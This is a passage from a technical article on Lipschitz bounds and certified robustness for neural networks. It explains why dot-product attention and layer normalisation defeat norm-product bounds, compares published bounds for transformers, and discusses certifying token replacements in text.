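$$g(x)=\tfrac12\big(\text{distance to the nearest input of class B}-\text{distance to the nearest input of class A}\big).$$

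When $x$ moves, each of the two distances changes by at most the length of the move, so the Lipschitz constant of $g$ is at most 1. At a certified input of class A, the second distance is zero and the first is more than $2\varepsilon$, so $g$ is above $\varepsilon$. By the same argument, $g$ is below $-\varepsilon$ at a certified input of class B. Every input in the set is therefore certified.

Photographs easily meet the condition on distances. If two ImageNet inputs, each with 150,528 values, differ by a typical 0.1 per value, they are about 39 apart, while a radius of 1 requires only that they be more than 2 apart. Distances this large easily allow an accurate classifier to have a small global Lipschitz constant.

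But $g$ gives each new image the class of the nearest stored image, which is a poor way to recognise photographs. The theorem does not show that a network can learn a function with a small constant that also classifies new images well. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find such networks, and that the computed bound may be too loose even if the true constant is small enough.

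Their own networks did not become as uniform as $g$. On CIFAR-10, the steepest slopes found near individual test images averaged 3.7, while the steepest slope found anywhere was 11.0. LipNeXt's blocks preserve the length of almost every small change, so a loose norm product can't explain its remaining loss of accuracy. Part of that loss comes from the network's limited size. On a subset of ImageNet with 400 classes, making a 32-block LipNeXt four times wider raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 blocks did not raise certified accuracy.

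## What happens with attention and very large models?

Twelve Gram steps bound the norm of a Llama-sized matrix in seconds. But the norms of all the weight matrices are not enough to give a Lipschitz bound for a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector called its embedding. Dense layers process each token separately, attention layers mix information between tokens, and normalisation layers rescale the vectors. The norm-product argument works for the dense layers but fails for attention and normalisation.

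### Attention multiplies its input by itself

An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. For tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the output at position $i$ is

$$y_i=W_V\sum_{j=1}^n p_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{e^{x_i^\top Ax_j}}{\sum_l e^{x_i^\top Ax_l}},\qquad A=\frac{W_Q^\top W_K}{\sqrt k}.$$

The query $W_Qx_i$ and the key $W_Kx_j$ are vectors of length $k$, and their dot product is a score that determines how strongly token $i$ attends to token $j$. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Most transformers run several such heads in parallel in every layer and combine their outputs with another matrix, $W_O$.

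Luo and colleagues prove that the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so it does not amplify perturbations. The attention scores can amplify them, because each score multiplies two parts of the input together. Like the function $x^2$, such a product gets steeper as its input grows.

For example, take three tokens that are single numbers, $0$, $r$ and $-r$, and set every weight to 1. The first token's scores are all zero, so it pays equal attention to all three tokens and its output is 0. If we move the first token slightly, its attention shifts towards $r$ or $-r$, and its output changes at the rate

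$$\frac{1+2r^2}3.$$

This slope is 1 for $r=1$, 67 for $r=10$ and 6,667 for $r=100$, although every matrix norm stays at 1. With $r=10$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to about 5.8. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) uses the same effect to prove that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Adding biases to the queries and keys does not make the constant finite.

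### Layer normalisation divides by the spread

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation $s$. For a vector with two entries, the result is $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$, depending on which entry is larger. The inputs $(1.001, 1)$ and $(1, 1.001)$ therefore give opposite outputs, which are 2,000 times as far apart as the inputs. For longer vectors, *LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the layer's derivative contains a factor of $1/s$, which grows without limit as the entries become equal.

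Real implementations instead divide by $\sqrt{s^2+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. This makes the Lipschitz constant finite, at $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ times the largest of the trained factors that rescale the entries afterwards. For the common choice $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ is about 316.

### Bounding the inputs

Normalisation solves attention's problem by limiting the length of each token's vector. For vectors with 768 entries, as in the small version of the language model GPT-2, the limit is $\sqrt{768}$, or about 27.7, before the trained rescaling. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that a real model has only finitely many possible inputs, so they are bounded even without normalisation.

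If no token is longer than $R$, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that the Lipschitz constant of one attention head is at most

$$\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n}.$$

For long tokens, this grows with the square of $R$ and the square root of the sequence length $n$. The dependence on $n$ is unavoidable at realistic lengths. If every token attends only to the same token, moving that token moves all $n$ outputs by the same amount, so the Euclidean length of the total change is $\sqrt n$ times that of the change in one output. For extremely long sequences there is a bound that does not depend on $n$, but it grows exponentially with $R^2$.

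Castin and colleagues also measured the slope of attention layers on extracts of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In the language model BERT and in an untrained GPT-2, the slope grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. In the trained GPT-2 it could grow faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because the token vectors had larger norms in longer texts. These are slopes at particular inputs, so they are not upper bounds.

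We can now bound a whole transformer, but the bound is too large to be useful. As an example, we use a transformer with 12 blocks, one attention head per block and 768 entries per token, on a text of 1,000 tokens. We assume that $A$ and all the weight matrices have norm 1, and that normalisation has $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ and no trained rescaling. In models that generate text, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, which reduces $4n+1$ in the formula to $n+1$. The bound for one attention layer is then about 42,000, and the normalisation before it multiplies this by 316. With the skip connections and the dense layers, the bound for the 12 blocks exceeds $10^{115}$.

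### Bounds that use the attention weights

A local bound can take into account where the attention goes. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, bound the slope of one head at a given input by

$$\|W_V\|\big(\|P\|+2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i\|M_i\|\big),$$

where $X$ contains the tokens as rows, $P$ contains the attention weights and $M_i=\mathrm{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^\top$ is the derivative of the softmax for token $i$. The norm of $M_i$ is 1/2 if token $i$ divides its attention equally between two tokens. It is zero if all the attention goes to one token, and $1/n$ if it is spread evenly over $n$ tokens.

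For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, this bound is 134, about twice the true slope of 67. Castin and colleagues' formula gives 625, but that value holds for every sequence of three tokens with norms of at most 10. In the worst case the new bound grows in proportion to $n$, faster than $\sqrt n$. Yudin and colleagues still found it tighter than earlier bounds in their tests on image transformers.

A certificate would require the largest value of this bound over all perturbations within the radius, since a perturbation also changes the attention weights. Yudin and colleagues use the bound to design a training penalty that makes image classifiers harder to attack, but they do not work out that maximum.

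*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) does certify whole regions, but only for one head at a time. Its method, which is related to LipSDP, replaces the products of queries and keys with the entries of a positive semidefinite matrix and bounds the exponential in the softmax from above with a straight line. Halving the radius cuts the bound's error to about a quarter, while the range over which the output can vary only halves, so the bound is relatively more accurate for small perturbations.

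Ataei tested the certificate on all 144 heads of the small GPT-2, and it was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. However, the perturbations start after layer normalisation, and the certificate bounds one head's contribution, not the model's final answer. Ataei also proves that solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, even for two tokens, if each entry can vary within an interval and the query can change. With a fixed query, it can be solved in polynomial time.

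### Replacing the dot product

Kim and colleagues propose scores based on distance, $-\|W_Qx_i-W_Kx_j\|^2/\sqrt k$, with the same matrix for queries and keys. In the example, the token at 0 then pays almost no attention to tokens at 10 and −10. Distant tokens could change the average a great deal, but their weights fall exponentially with the squared distance, so the slope stays bounded for inputs of any size. Each head also multiplies its output by $W_Q^\top W_Q/\sqrt k$. For one head, the bound is

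$$\sqrt{\frac nk}\,\big(4\varphi^{-1}(n-1)+1\big)\,\|W_Q\|^2\,\|W_V\|\,\|W_O\|,\qquad \varphi(x)=x\,e^{x+1}.$$

It grows roughly as $\sqrt n\,\ln n$, so going from 100 to 1,000 tokens multiplies it by about five.

The formula printed in the paper omits the square on $\|W_Q\|$, so the bound it gives is too small. If two tokens are single numbers far apart, with $W_Q=10$ and the other weights equal to 1, then each token attends only to itself. The head multiplies each token by 100, but the printed bound is 30.

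Qi and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between query and key. They divide each query, key and value vector $v$ by $\sqrt{\|v\|^2+\epsilon}$, which makes its length almost 1, and multiply the scores by a constant $\tau$ and the output by a constant $\nu$. Their Euclidean bound is

$$\frac{2\nu}{\sqrt\epsilon}\Big(n(n-1)\,\tau\,\|W_K\|+(n-1)\,\tau\,\|W_Q\|+n\,\|W_V\|\Big).$$

This bound grows with the square of the sequence length and again involves division by a small number. For 128 tokens, $\nu=1$, $\tau=12$ and $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, the first term is 390 million times the norm of $W_K$. LipsFormer also replaces layer normalisation with a version that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, and so has a Lipschitz constant close to 1. The model was designed for stable training, and the paper provides no robustness certificates.

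### Capping the weights during training

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, keep the dot product but limit every weight matrix after each training step. They remove layer normalisation, divide the scores by $k$ instead of $\sqrt k$, and replace each skip connection with a weighted average of a block's input and output. If $q$, $k$ and $v$ now stand for the largest sizes of the queries, keys and values, their bound for the core of an attention layer is

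$$\max\big(1,\ v\cdot\max(q,k)\big).$$

The bound does not depend on sequence length because it measures a change by the token that changes most. Converting the output for a whole sequence of $n$ tokens to Euclidean distance would bring back a factor of $\sqrt n$. The size of a token is its root mean square, which is its Euclidean length divided by the square root of its number of entries. A matrix that turns 768 entries into scores for 50,000 words can have a norm of 1 in this measure and a spectral norm of about 8. The bounds are therefore not directly comparable with those for image classifiers.

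A transformer with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's works, predicted the next character with 60% accuracy under a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for an ordinary model from an existing project, although that model may not have been carefully tuned. The results were much worse with 145 million parameters and text from the internet.

| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
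|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Capped | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Capped | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Capped | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer, retrained | none | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 61 |

The capped model that matched the ordinary one also needed four times as much training text. The bound for LipsFormer is probably too low, because Newhouse and colleagues used the head size, 128, in place of the number of tokens in Qi and colleagues' formula.

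The bound grows so large because errors compound in two ways. With a cap of 16, each block can raise the limit on token size about tenfold, and attention's bound grows with the square of that limit. The layers' bounds are then multiplied together. The actual activations stayed small, so the true Lipschitz constant is probably far below $10^{264}$, but nobody has proved a useful bound for this model. With a margin of 3, the radius certified by the $10^{264}$ bound would be far smaller than the smallest positive number in 32-bit floating point.

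Newhouse and colleagues enforced some of the spectral norm caps with two steps of power iteration per update, and the resulting norms exceeded the cap by around 10%. A certificate would need recomputed upper bounds on the norms, though this would barely change a Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$.

In their October 2026 review, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they considered Lipschitz-bounded transformers better suited to stable training than to certification. Ataei's paper, which appeared a month later, certifies single heads and does not change this assessment. The 2026 competition showed that local verifiers can handle some tasks on small image transformers. Hu and colleagues avoided attention in LipNeXt because it "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control".

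### From embeddings to words

Text poses a further problem, even with a good Lipschitz bound. An attacker can only replace one token with another, which moves the embedding by a fixed distance. A Euclidean certificate covers the replacement only if this distance is below the certified radius. Suppose the radius is 0.5 and replacing "film" with "movie" moves the embedding by 0.4. The certificate covers this replacement, but not two replacements of the same size, which together move the input by $0.4\sqrt2$, or about 0.57.

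Typical distances can be much larger. If two unrelated words have embeddings of length 27.7 at right angles to each other, replacing one word with the other moves the input by 39. With a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 10, the general formula would require a margin of more than 550. Most of the points that a certificate covers are not the embeddings of any text. The certificate also doesn't cover inserted or deleted words, which change the number of tokens and shift the later ones.

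Distance between embeddings is also a poor measure of meaning. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) gives negation as an example of how a model can be too smooth. If adding "not" barely changes the model's internal vectors, the model may fail to distinguish a sentence from its negation. The paper measures distance by how far one set of token vectors must move to match another, which also works for texts of different lengths.

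A certificate designed for text can instead start from a list of allowed replacements for each word. Ataei shows how to find the exact worst case for one attention head. Fix the query token, and let $s_j$ be the score of token $j$ and $h_j$ its contribution to the output in the direction of interest. The head's output in that direction is $\sum_j e^{s_j}h_j/\sum_j e^{s_j}$, which reaches a threshold $t$ exactly when

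$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j-t)\ge0.$$

Each term depends on only one word, so we can choose the replacement that maximises each term separately. Repeating this for different values of $t$ gives the largest possible output, and repeating the whole calculation for each allowed query covers changes to the query too. With five choices for each of 20 words there are 95 trillion texts, but testing a threshold for a given query takes only about 100 terms.

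This certificate covers every combination of the listed replacements, however far apart their embeddings are. It does not cover unlisted words, and to cover a whole model, it would have to account for many layers. After the first attention layer, each token's vector also depends on other words, so the replacements can no longer be chosen independently.
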